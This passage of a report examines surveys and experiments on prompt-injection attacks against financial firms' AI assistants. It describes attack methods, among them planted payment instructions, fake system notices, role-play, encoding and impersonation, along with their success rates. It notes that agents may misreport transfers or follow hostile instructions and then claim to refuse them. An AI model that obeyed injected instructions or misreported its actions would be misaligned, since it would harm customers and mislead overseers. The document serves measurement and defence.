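The gap isn't statistically significant on either reading, so Deep Instinct's "significantly" is wrong in the technical sense. Financial firms may well have had more of these attacks, since criminals want the money they hold, but this survey was too small to show it. If the true rates were 45% and 38%, Sapio would have needed about 360 financial respondents, with the same 400 in other sectors, for a 7-point gap to be significant.

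Finance doesn't have the highest rate in the survey. Help Net Security reports that half of the respondents in critical infrastructure, such as energy, utilities and transport, had experienced AI-driven attacks. The six sectors outside finance share about 400 respondents, an average of 67 each, so the difference between that 50% and finance's 45% could easily be chance as well. But the higher rate in critical infrastructure contradicts both Deep Instinct's heading and the Axios story.

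### The sponsor and the respondents

Deep Instinct makes money when financial firms worry about AI-powered attacks. It sells what it calls preemptive data security, which its finance article presents as the answer to the survey's findings. The article quotes Froggett calling the company's "unique deep learning approach" the most effective defence, and ends by offering readers a free scan. Baker (2025), the company's senior vice-president of marketing, also used the survey in *Voice of SecOps Spotlight* in November 2025 to warn retailers about the weeks around Black Friday.

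This doesn't mean that anyone invented the answers, and a separate polling firm did the interviews. A sponsor usually influences a survey through the wording of the questions and the choice of which results to publicise. With seven sectors and dozens of questions, some result will nearly always make a given industry look especially threatened. Neither the finance article nor the press release gives the exact question Sapio asked or defines "AI-powered".

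Commercial interest can't fully explain high figures, because sponsors with similar interests get very different results. Team8, a venture fund that invests in cybersecurity, surveyed about 110 chief information security officers in 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that nearly a quarter said their companies had experienced an AI-powered attack in the past year. That is some 14 points below the overall rate in Deep Instinct's survey, a gap that chance can't easily explain. A year later, the fraud-prevention company BioCatch surveyed people in charge of fraud, money-laundering checks, risk and compliance in 25 countries. *Banking security leaders see AI as the industry's top threat* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) reports that 80% said their institution had already encountered attackers using AI agents.

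Attackers' use of AI grew over that year, but the three surveys also asked different questions of people in different jobs, and their results include both alarming and reassuring numbers. A fraud manager sees scams against the bank's customers every day, while a chief information security officer may count only attacks on the company's own systems.

Respondents also often can't tell whether an attack involved AI, because a well-written phishing email looks the same whether a person or a language model wrote it. Team8 concluded that surveys probably underestimate AI-enabled attacks for this reason. Surveys can also overestimate them, since staff who have heard a lot about AI-written phishing may attribute every fluent scam to AI.

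Deep Instinct's own results raise doubts about how well respondents understood the subject. Two-thirds were confused about basic AI definitions, and only 28% could correctly explain that deep learning is a kind of machine learning. A security analyst can recognise a deepfaked phone call without knowing these definitions, but Help Net Security reports that understanding was even poorer in critical infrastructure, the sector with the highest rate of reported attacks. Healthcare and public sector organisations reported fewer attacks, and Deep Instinct warned that their low concern might reflect a lack of awareness rather than a lower risk. If that lack of awareness also reduced the number of attacks they reported, misunderstanding could just as well have raised the rate in other sectors.

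These respondents would find prompt injection even harder to report accurately. A finance director who has sent money to an impostor eventually finds out, but a bank may never learn that its assistant leaked a draft rating in the address of an invisible image unless someone examines the network logs. A survey can therefore miss successful attacks while counting clumsy ones that did no harm.

### Attacked or breached

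Surveys often blur the difference between an attack, which is an attempt, and a breach, which is an attempt that worked. Deep Instinct's respondents had "experienced" an attack, which could mean anything from a phishing email that someone deleted to the loss of a customer database. Help Net Security, describing the same survey, wrote of organisations "falling victim" to attacks, which suggests that the attackers succeeded.

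Many respondents seem to have had serious attacks in mind. By April 2025 nearly every company with 1,000 employees must have received at least one phishing email written with AI, so if emails that were simply deleted counted, the figure should have been close to 100%. That 71% named data theft also suggests that the attacks worked. But if those answers are accurate, about a third of large US financial firms lost sensitive data to AI-powered attackers within a year, which is hard to believe. US states require companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen, and thefts on that scale would have produced a great many notices (though a notice need not mention AI). Some respondents may instead have ticked the consequences they thought such attacks generally have.

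How plausible the claim about prompt injection is depends on the same ambiguity. If one hostile message to a chatbot counts as an attack, the claim might be true, and the figure might even be too low. Any bank with a public chat assistant can expect customers to try to make it misbehave, as Twitter users did with the recruitment startup's account in 2022. However, few people would describe those pranks as attacks on proprietary insights.

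The claim would be extraordinary if it meant, more strictly, that attackers had got these firms' models to disclose confidential business information. In the Cambridge survey of late 2025, 71% of financial firms were piloting or using generative AI. If 45% of all firms had suffered such a breach, that would be nearly two-thirds of the firms with a generative model to attack, many of which were still running pilots. Such a high rate would also be hard to reconcile with *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026), published in August 2026, a year after Deep Instinct's survey. It reported that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of the most serious software weaknesses, still ranked prompt injection as the greatest threat to applications built on language models, but its headline described incidents as limited.

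## What other surveys of financial firms report

Deep Instinct's 45% counted attacks that criminals carried out with AI, so it doesn't show how many financial firms had suffered attacks on their own AI systems. Surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, Thales, the University of Cambridge and the Bank of England come closer to measuring that. Their figures range from 19% to 62%, mostly because they measure different things. Some count incidents that firms report, some count firms that have noticed an increase in attacks, and others count firms that are worried. None of them measures the share of financial firms that have suffered a prompt injection.

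### Incidents that firms say they have had

The Cloud Security Alliance ran its survey from 15 January to 1 March 2026. According to its *2026 Industry Survey Report* (2026), a condensed version of the full report, 20% of respondents reported an AI-related incident or breach, 21% were unsure whether there had been one, and nearly a third skipped the question.

These answers concern experience, but they cover a very broad range of it. A bank could answer yes because of a prompt injection or because a clerk had pasted customer records into a public chatbot. The 20% is therefore a poor measure of how common prompt injection is, since it may account for only a small part of that figure.

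The skipped answers also make the figure hard to interpret. If the Cloud Security Alliance calculated it from all 340 responses, 68 people reported an incident. If it left out the 110 or so who skipped the question, only about 46 did, which is 14% of everyone surveyed. People who skipped may have had incidents they didn't want to disclose, since the Cloud Security Alliance suggests that rules on reporting incidents influenced the number of answers. If everyone who was unsure or skipped the question had had an incident, the rate would be 60% or 73%, depending on the base. The survey data don't exclude these upper limits, though they aren't realistic.

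Not all of the respondents worked at financial firms. Banks and credit unions employed 37% of them and fintechs 19%. The rest included people from insurers, investment managers, cloud providers, regulators and professional associations. The Cloud Security Alliance advises readers to treat the results as a rough guide rather than as statistically precise.

IBM's annual study of data breaches covers all sectors and separates attacks that use AI from attacks that target it. IBM (2026) reports that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, mostly through deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware. It also reports that more than 20% of organisations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The law firm Alston & Bird gives this figure as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier. Prompt injection falls under the 21%, which covers every kind of attack on an AI system.

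The 21% comes from a study of 602 organisations that had breaches of some kind between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, did the study for IBM. Because every organisation in the group had been breached, the figure doesn't apply to organisations in general, although IBM described the group only as "organizations" in the headline of its press release.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss from a prompt injection incident at $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. It doesn't report the number of prompt injection incidents. The 21% is about 126 organisations, whose incidents also included model inversion, a kind of training data extraction. Many of the incidents began with ordinary weaknesses such as compromised APIs and badly configured cloud services. The average for prompt injection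 could easily be based on a few dozen cases.

IBM also uses the word "breach" loosely. In the previous edition, IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations had breaches of AI models or applications and that 8% didn't know whether they had. Only 60% of the AI-related incidents compromised data, so about 8% of the organisations studied would have had data compromised this way. The study included only organisations that had already been through a breach.

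Gartner's 32% is also a cross-sector figure, and its survey question was worded closest to prompt injection. Gartner asked about attacks, whether or not they worked, while IBM asked organisations that had already suffered breaches.

### What the 62% from Thales is a share of

The largest figure linked to prompt injection comes from Thales, a French technology and defence company that sells encryption and other data security products. 451 Research, part of S&P Global, ran the web survey for Thales in 20 countries. Of the 3,120 respondents, 237 worked in financial services, and Thales published their results separately in May 2026. Thales lists prompt injection and sensitive data disclosure as the top increasing categories of attack on AI, with a figure of 62%. Misinformation is third at 49%, so the 62% probably applies to each of the two categories rather than to both together.

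The 62% is the share that reported an increase in attacks, which doesn't show how often attacks happen. A bank whose chatbot received two hostile messages last year and four this year would count towards it, but a bank that received a steady thousand a month would not.

Thales doesn't state which respondents the 62% is a share of, but its full report, Thales (2026), contains a strong clue. According to a note, the chart of rising attacks on cloud management systems covers only the 988 respondents who reported an increase in such attacks. Elsewhere in the report, respondents ranked the top three targets of attack, and 288 put cloud management systems first, 403 second and 297 third, which also adds up to 988. So Thales seems to have asked only the respondents who had already named a target which attacks on it were rising.

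The financial chart of rising attacks on cloud management systems also appears to cover only the respondents who ranked those systems among the top three targets, who were 69 of the 237 in that edition. All seven percentages in the chart match a whole number of people out of 69 (for example, 70% is 48 people and 65% is 45). If Thales had used all 237 respondents, the chance of all seven matching would be about 7%.

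If Thales treated AI in the same way, the base for the 62% is the 55 financial respondents who ranked AI or agent-based applications among the top three targets. Then

$$0.62 \times 55 \approx 34 \text{ people}, \qquad \frac{34}{237} \approx 14\%$$

The 49% for misinformation also fits a group of 55, since it would be 27 people. These two matches are weak evidence by themselves, because more than half of all whole percentages can come from a group of that size, but together with the cloud charts they make the narrow base likely. In that case, about one in seven financial respondents reported that prompt injection was rising, and about one in nine, rather than "nearly half", saw an increase in misinformation and deepfakes.

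The 62% could still turn out to cover all 237 people, but even then it would measure a trend and not a rate.

### Figures that measure worry

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance had no security product to sell and surveyed more organisations than most. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), 48% of respondents flagged adversarial AI as a top concern. This figure measures concern, which a bank can have without ever being attacked, but it could be misread as a rate of attacks because it is another "nearly half" from a survey about finance.

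The 48% isn't a figure for financial firms, either. Of the 628 organisations in the survey, 352 were financial firms, 146 were companies selling AI and 130 were central banks and other regulators. Their answers differed:

$$\frac{352 \times 50\% + 130 \times 57\% + 146 \times 35\%}{628} \approx 48\%$$

The figure for financial firms alone was 50%. Regulators were more worried, and AI vendors were considerably less worried, perhaps because vendors have a commercial reason to think their products are safe.

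Respondents could also have understood "adversarial AI" in two ways. Machine-learning researchers mostly use "adversarial" for inputs designed to fool a model, which would include prompt injection. But the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance connects "adversarial AI-related cyber threats" to Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos, a model that is often better than people at hacking, and in that case the AI is the attacker's tool.

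The same ambiguity affects the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. The survey, the fourth in a series, came out on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), an article on a Scottish technology news site, reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version. When asked about the risk of AI-related cyber threats being exploited at scale, 57% rated it high or severe at present, and 80% did so for the next one to three years.

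These firms were probably thinking of more than their own chatbots. Although 80% of those that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, only 16% used them for automated customer communications and 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as initiating payments or executing trades. Firms that limit their agents this way are less exposed to prompt injection, but they still face criminals who use AI.

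The Cloud Security Alliance asked about prompt injection by name. When respondents picked the three greatest security risks of using AI, 19% chose prompt injection or jailbreaks, compared with 61% who chose leakage of sensitive data. The Alliance thinks the lower figure could reflect growing confidence in models and their safeguards, or a focus on more immediate problems.

The list of answers may partly explain this, because it mixed causes with effects. Someone worried about a hostile document that makes an assistant leak a draft rating could have chosen prompt injection, leakage of sensitive data, theft through retrieval tools (27%) or excessive permissions for agents (33%). Limited to three answers, many people would pick the harm they fear over the technique that causes it. The 19% therefore probably understates concern about prompt injection, and it does not measure how often the attack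 happens.

### Why the figures differ

| Survey and backer | Who answered | What the figure counts | Figure | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Anjuna | 340 people in or around finance, January to March 2026 | An AI-related incident or breach | 20%, with 21% unsure | Experience |
| Same | Same | Prompt injection or jailbreaks among the three greatest AI risks | 19% | Worry |
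| Thales | 237 people in finance, published May 2026 | Prompt injection and data disclosure increasing | 62%, probably of 55 people | Rise |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, with UK government support | 628 organisations, 352 of them financial firms, October 2025 to January 2026 | Adversarial AI as a top concern | 48%, or 50% of financial firms | Worry |
| Bank of England and FCA | 196 UK financial firms, published October 2026 | High or severe current risk from AI-related cyber threats | 57% | Worry |
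| IBM | 602 organisations with a data breach, March 2025 to February 2026 | A breach targeting AI models or applications | 21% | Experience |
| Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders in all sectors, March to May 2025 | An attack through an AI application's prompt in the past 12 months | 32% | Experience |
| Kroll, as reported by PYMNTS | Companies | A security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years | 76% | Experience |

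Only the figures for experience of attacks could be attack rates, and they range from 20% to 76%. Chance can't explain a range that wide, because a random sample the size of Gartner's would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

Wording probably matters most, because more people can truthfully say yes to a question that covers more kinds of event. In an extreme case, 97% of respondents in the full Thales report said that AI-generated false information had harmed their organisation in some way. The possible harms included hiring fraud, trademark abuse, damage to reputation and deepfakes used to impersonate colleagues by email, and few large companies could say they had experienced none of them. Kroll's "security incident involving AI applications or models" is similarly broad, whereas Gartner asked only about attacks that used the prompt.

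Kroll also asked about two years instead of one. Suppose 32% of companies suffered a prompt attack each year. Over two years, 64% would have had one if no company was attacked in both years, or 54% if being attacked in one year didn't affect a company's chance of being attacked in the other. Some companies are more exposed than others and get attacked repeatedly, so the real two-year figure would be lower than 54%. The longer period can explain much of the gap between Gartner's and Kroll's figures, but not all of it.

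The sponsor's interests explain little here too. The survey Anjuna paid for found the lowest incident rate in the table, and the highest figure for worry came from two public bodies, the Bank of England and the FCA. Commercial interest shows more clearly in how companies present their results. Thales listed the 62% among its key findings without saying which group of respondents it was a percentage of, which makes prompt injection look about four times as widespread as it would with the likely group stated.

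Headline figures can also be wrong. On a question unrelated to prompt injection, the Cloud Security Alliance press release reports that 91% of respondents had moderate to strong support from senior leaders. The condensed report gives 43% for strong support and 38% for moderate, which adds up to 81%.

Taken together, two of the surveys allow a rough estimate of how many financial firms have breaches of their AI systems. In the financial edition of the Thales survey, 21% of respondents reported a cloud breach in the past 12 months and 13% reported a breach on the firm's own premises. Some firms may have had both, so between 21% and 34% had at least one. If IBM's 21% also holds for financial firms that have had a breach, then

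$$0.21 \times 0.21 \approx 4\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.34 \times 0.21 \approx 7\%$$

of financial firms have a breach that targets an AI system in a given year, and prompt injection would account for only some of these. The calculation combines unrelated samples with different definitions of a breach, so it is good only for the order of magnitude. It also leaves out failed attacks, which is one reason it comes out so far below Gartner's 32%.

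Even without this estimate, the Thales figures are hard to reconcile with the strict version of the claim, that nearly half of financial firms lost proprietary information to prompt injection within a year. That would be more breaches than the Thales respondents reported from all causes. The claim could be true only if it covered a longer period, or if most firms hadn't noticed or hadn't counted what their assistants leaked.

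### How wrong answers distort a rate

Even a well-worded question can produce a misleading rate if some people answer it wrongly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pollster surveys 1,000 banks, and attackers have tried prompt injection on 100 of them. Of those 100, 80 say so, and the other 20 have forgotten or prefer to keep quiet. Of the 900 that nobody attacked, a quarter, or 225, wrongly say yes. Some have confused prompt injection with AI-written phishing, and others are thinking of a chatbot that gave a strange answer without being attacked. In total, 305 banks report an attack.

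The survey therefore shows a rate of 30.5%, three times the true one, and nearly three-quarters of the banks that said yes were wrong. In general, if *p* is the true share of banks attacked, *s* the share of those that say so and *f* the share of the rest that wrongly say yes, the survey will show

$$r = ps + (1-p)f = 0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.25 = 0.305$$

False reports distort a survey's results most when real attacks are rare, because many more banks could then give a false report than a true one. In the example, 25% of banks would report an attack even if none had been attacked. With the original number of attacks, if only 5% of the unattacked banks answered wrongly, 12.5% of all banks would report an attack, which is much closer to the true rate.

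A pollster who knew the error rates could correct for them by rearranging the formula:

$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.305-0.25}{0.80-0.25} = 0.10$$

But the estimate depends heavily on *f*. With the same result of 30.5%, the true rate would be 17.5% if 20% of the unattacked banks had answered wrongly, and only 1% if 30% had. To measure *f*, researchers would have to check a sample of answers against the banks' own records, which banks rarely let outsiders see. An easier precaution is to ask everyone who says yes which system the attack reached and what it made the model do. People who were thinking of a phishing email would find that hard to answer.

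The confusion about AI terms among Deep Instinct's respondents suggests that this question isn't simple, though an error rate of a quarter would be high if it were.

### Attacks that nobody notices

Undetected attacks, by contrast, make the figure too low. Suppose instead that attackers have tried prompt injection on 400 of the 1,000 banks, but only 100 of the 400 have noticed. If 80 of those 100 answer yes and no other bank does, the survey shows 8% when the true rate is 40%.

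Now suppose the banks also make the same kind of mistake as before. Attackers left 600 banks alone and another 300 missed an attack, so 900 banks know of no attack. If a quarter of these 900 say yes anyway, that again adds 225 answers to the 80, and the survey shows 30.5%. This is the same result as in the first example, although the true rate is now four times as high. Even with a larger sample, the pollster couldn't tell the two cases apart, because respondents can only report what they know or think they know.

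Real financial firms probably miss attacks on their AI systems. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 94% of the firms that completed the full version had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT reports that only around half tested for leaks. Ongoing monitoring and periodic reviews of AI systems were no more common. A firm that never tests whether its assistant leaks data will learn of a leak only if a customer complains or the data turns up somewhere else.

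The Cloud Security Alliance similarly says that monitoring tools may not recognise a generative model's activity as suspicious. It interprets the 21% of respondents who were unsure about incidents as a possible sign that firms have no AI-specific monitoring. Other respondents may have confidently answered no only because their tools had raised no alert.

Knowledge of attacks can also be uneven within a firm. In the Thales financial survey, 72% of top executives said their organisation had never had a cloud breach, compared with 49% of security practitioners. Most of these people presumably worked at different firms, so the gap may partly reflect real differences between firms. But those differences probably don't explain a gap this large, and Thales suspects that executives are less aware of past breaches. Surveys of mostly executives will therefore tend to produce lower reported rates than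 surveys of security staff.

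## Experiments that measure how often attacks succeed

Experimenters plant the attacks themselves, so unlike firms answering surveys, they know how many attempts they made and can check whether each one worked. This makes their figures more exact than survey figures, but they cover only what happens once an attacker's text has reached a model.

### A simulated workplace with a planted instruction

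AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks on which researchers can compare models. One of its simulated settings is a bank account. The agent gets a legitimate task, such as paying a bill saved as a text file, and the tools to read files and transfer money. The researchers plant an instruction in material the agent will read during the task, such as a line in the bill telling it to send money to an attacker. When the agent stops, a program checks the simulated account to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether any money went to the attacker.

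Inspecting the account is a more reliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded than reading the agent's reply, because an agent can report a transfer it never made, or refuse an instruction in its final message after already following it.

The main result is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that reached the attacker's goal}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

The attack success rate counts a leaked postcode the same as a million-dollar transfer. It also doesn't show whether the agent is useful, since an agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score of 0%. AgentDojo therefore also measures whether the agent completes the user's task, such as paying a bill.

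"All attempts" can also mean different things. In one test of its browser agent, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counted only the attacks that the model encountered, excluding attempts where the agent never opened the hostile page. That is reasonable for a test of the model, but a bank's assistant may never retrieve a hostile email in its archive, so the bank's rate of successful attacks per hostile email could be much lower.

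AgentDojo is now mostly of historical interest for the strongest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of that model, reports that Claude models have saturated most public benchmarks for prompt injection, meaning that they score too close to perfect for the benchmarks to distinguish between them. Anthropic's prompt injection results for Opus 5 come from harder tests and don't include an AgentDojo score. A good score on a fixed benchmark is weak reassurance because a model that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one.

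### FinVault's simulated financial firms

AgentDojo's account holder pays bills, which has little to do with a compliance department's work. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test built around that kind of work. Its 31 scenarios include loan approval, insurance underwriting and checks on money laundering, and each has its own database that the agent can change.

In one scenario, the agent reviews international transfers. It can search sanctions lists, compare invoices with contracts, reject a transfer, split it into smaller ones or send it irrevocably. An attacker could exploit five weaknesses in the scenario. For example, the agent might send money after a sanctions search finds a match, or split $50,000 into ten payments of $5,000 to stay below the threshold for reporting to the authorities.

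There are 107 such weaknesses across the 31 scenarios, which Yang and colleagues based on violations that regulators had found at real firms. For each weakness, a program checks the values the agent passed to its tools, the change in the database and the content of the conversation. The attack counts as a success only if all three meet the conditions set for a violation.

Compliance professionals and security researchers wrote the first attacks, language models generated variants, and security experts checked the results. Applying eight techniques to each of 107 weaknesses produced 856 attacks. Two of the techniques count as prompt injection. One puts fake tool data in the user's message, and the other imitates a system notice that overrides the agent's instructions. Four are jailbreaks: assigning the agent a role, escalating gradually over several messages, hiding the request in an encoding,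 and presenting it as hypothetical. The last two, which Yang and colleagues call "financially adapted", are impersonating someone in authority and applying emotional pressure.

The attacks targeted ten models, with no security instructions added to their system prompts. In the table below, the prompt injection column averages the results for the two injection techniques, and the last column shows the share of the 107 weaknesses that at least one of the eight techniques exploited.

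| Model (maker) | All attacks | Prompt injection | Weaknesses exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 50% | 51% | 86% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | 42% | 41% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 38% | 41% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 36% | 35% | 77% |
| GPT-5-Mini (OpenAI) | 27% | 27% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 24% | 24% | 55% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview (Google) | 24% | 23% | 53% |
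| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 16% | 19% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 7% | 6% | 26% |

Success depended far more on the model than on the kind of attack. Fake system notices, for example, worked 64% of the time on Qwen3-Max but only 4% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaged over the ten models, prompt injection and jailbreaks each succeeded 27% of the time, and the financially adapted attacks 26%. Faking a system notice was therefore about as effective as claiming to be an auditor or saying that a patient needed surgery the next day. Individual techniques varied more, from 21% for encoded requests to 33% for role-play.

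Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the Claude models' low rates. The models separate the operator's instructions from the user's text more strictly, and they tend to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Asking for clarification may make them look a little safer than they are, because each conversation could last only ten turns. If a model was still asking questions at the end, the attack counted as a failure, although a real attacker could have answered them.

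The paper's data don't fully support some of its other conclusions. It describes financially adapted attacks as a significantly greater threat than purely technical ones, but in its results they succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 22% for the two technical methods (fake tool data and encoding). The text also reports a 64.5% success rate for gradual escalation on Qwen3-Max, while the results table lists 38.3%.

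The comparison between sectors is even less reliable. Yang and colleagues conclude that insurance is the easiest sector to attack, with a success rate of up to 65%, and that credit is one of the hardest. However, their list of scenarios puts the automated review of insurance claims under credit, and a credit review for supply chain finance under insurance. Either the labels in the list or the sector averages are mixed up, so an insurer can't conclude much from the 65%.

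FinVault also provides little evidence about the theft of proprietary information. Only 13 of the 107 weaknesses involve leaks, while 67 involve broken compliance rules or fraudulent approvals. Every attack arrives in the user's own message, so FinVault tests direct injection by a dishonest customer or colleague but not indirect injection, such as malicious text in an invoice.

The success rates depend on the simulated tools as well as the models. In the transfer scenario, the payment tool has a setting that skips the sanctions check, and one of the attacks gets the agent to use it. A bank whose payment tool lacked that setting would be safe from this attack, whichever model it used. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations differ from working financial systems in scale and complexity. Zeng and colleagues note that much research on defences still relies on simplified benchmarks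 instead of real financial conditions.

All ten models are now at least about a year old, which is a long time in this field.

### Newer models and their system cards

Leading AI companies publish a system card with each major model, but they don't all disclose the same things. In an early 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave prompt injection scores without showing how they changed over repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its earlier models, but gave no absolute attack success rates for different uses. OpenAI had also reported that outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours attacking the original GPT-5, but that figure doesn't measure how often the attacks succeeded.

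Anthropic's card for Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, is more detailed. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. All the attacks are indirect, and the results are for versions of the models that reason at length before they act.

| Agent's work | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards on |
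|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The safeguards are separate programs that inspect what tools return and, in the browser test, also block dangerous actions. Even without them, Opus 5 followed hostile instructions roughly a tenth as often as Opus 4.8.

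Some of that improvement may come from the way Anthropic ran the tests. In the software test, the attacker was Shade, an automated system from the security company Gray Swan that learns from the results of its attempts. Shade practised on an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it against the newest ones. A new model can therefore do well partly because attacks that worked on the earlier models no longer work on it, and an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might succeed more often.

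In other respects, laboratory attackers have an easier job than criminals. Anthropic points out that they practise on the exact scenarios in the test and get many attempts at each. A criminal usually doesn't know how a bank has set up its assistant, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

The rates also depend heavily on the agent's task. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, followed hostile instructions in 0.45% of attempts when writing software but 29.7% when using a browser, both without safeguards. The browser attacks came from professional human attackers rather than Shade, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, a bank can't assume that a model's score as a coding agent applies to an assistant that reads web pages.

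The trend continued after July. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for fast, repetitive work, is also much better than its predecessor at ignoring hidden commands. That matters to banks because a customer service desk handling thousands of simple questions a day is more likely to run a cheap model than a flagship.

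### Attacks from a public competition

Public competitions let many people look for attacks that a laboratory's own staff might not think of. In one competition, Gray Swan asked people to plant hidden instructions that would make leading models do something harmful and irreversible. Across 28 scenarios, participants tried to get agents to leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or make an unintended payment. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several AI companies, including Anthropic, helped turn the results into a benchmark. It contains 1,130 attacks, about 40 per scenario, chosen because they worked well across different models.

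A single attack from this collection succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. The rates for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT 5.6 were 20.0% (Sol), 30.4% (Terra) and 43.9% (Luna). Sol is the most capable of the three, so a bank that runs Terra or Luna shouldn't rely on Sol's score.

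Anthropic ran this comparison and has an interest in the outcome. However, it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while it tested rival models as their makers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards. If that difference affected the ranking, it probably worked against Claude. Anthropic also warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because participants had developed their attacks against that model.

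These rates would overestimate how often an average hostile email succeeds, because the benchmark contains the best attacks the participants found. They are more relevant to a bank facing a skilled attacker, or an unskilled one who has copied a skilled attacker's work.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the others, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

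$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real results are lower than the formula predicts, sometimes much lower. The table compares its predictions with the competition results and with figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on another Gray Swan benchmark. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

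| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The main reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a tenth of banks' assistants have a flaw that lets 10% of attacks succeed, and attacks on the rest always fail. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. In fact, 100 attempts would breach nearly all of the flawed assistants and none of the others, so the true figure is about 10%.

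Anthropic tested attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was 7.5%, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, we would expect at least one success in about nine of them. The 0.54% average is therefore less useful to a bank than knowing whether its own assistant resembles the vulnerable scenario.

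A single success rate may not be enough to rank models, as the results for the two Claude models in FinVault show. Slightly fewer attacks succeeded against Haiku 4.5 than against Sonnet 4.5 (57 of 856 against 63), but they exploited more of the weaknesses (28 of 107 against 22). Haiku would be the better choice against attackers who try once, and Sonnet against attackers who try all eight techniques, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

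Attempts also affect each other because people react to them. An attacker learns from each failure and can improve the next attempt, which raises the odds of success above what the formula gives. The odds fall if the bank notices the failures and blocks the attacker, or if the model's maker trains the next version to resist that attack. Sending the same text again may achieve nothing. In FinVault, Yang and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so a repeated attack would normally have produced the same result.

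Results at different banks can also be linked, because many banks use the same supplier's model. Suppose 100 banks each receive one hostile email that has a 1% chance of making the bank's assistant leak data. On average, one bank leaks data, whether or not the results are linked. If the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one bank does. If all 100 banks run identical assistants that react identically, there is a 99% chance that none leaks data and a 1% chance that they all do at once. Real banks are somewhere between these two cases, and regulators have more reason than any single bank to worry about many banks leaking data at once.

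Repetition also explains a much-quoted early result. In a 2023 online game run by the training company Immersive Labs, 88% of participants tricked a chatbot into revealing a secret, according to the company's 2024 report. The game had several levels of increasing difficulty, and the 88% includes everyone who passed at least one. It is the share of players who succeeded, with repeated tries allowed, rather than the share of attempts. By the formula, a player with a 2% chance on each attempt would have an 87% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. The chatbots of 2023 were also much easier to fool than current models.

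### Why a success rate can't give the number of firms attacked

In all of these experiments, the researchers choose the number of attempts and make sure that each one has a target, so the results don't measure the number of financial firms that criminals have attacked.

Suppose criminals target a share *a* of all firms and make *n* independent attempts against each, with a success rate of *p*. The share of firms that suffer at least one successful attack is then

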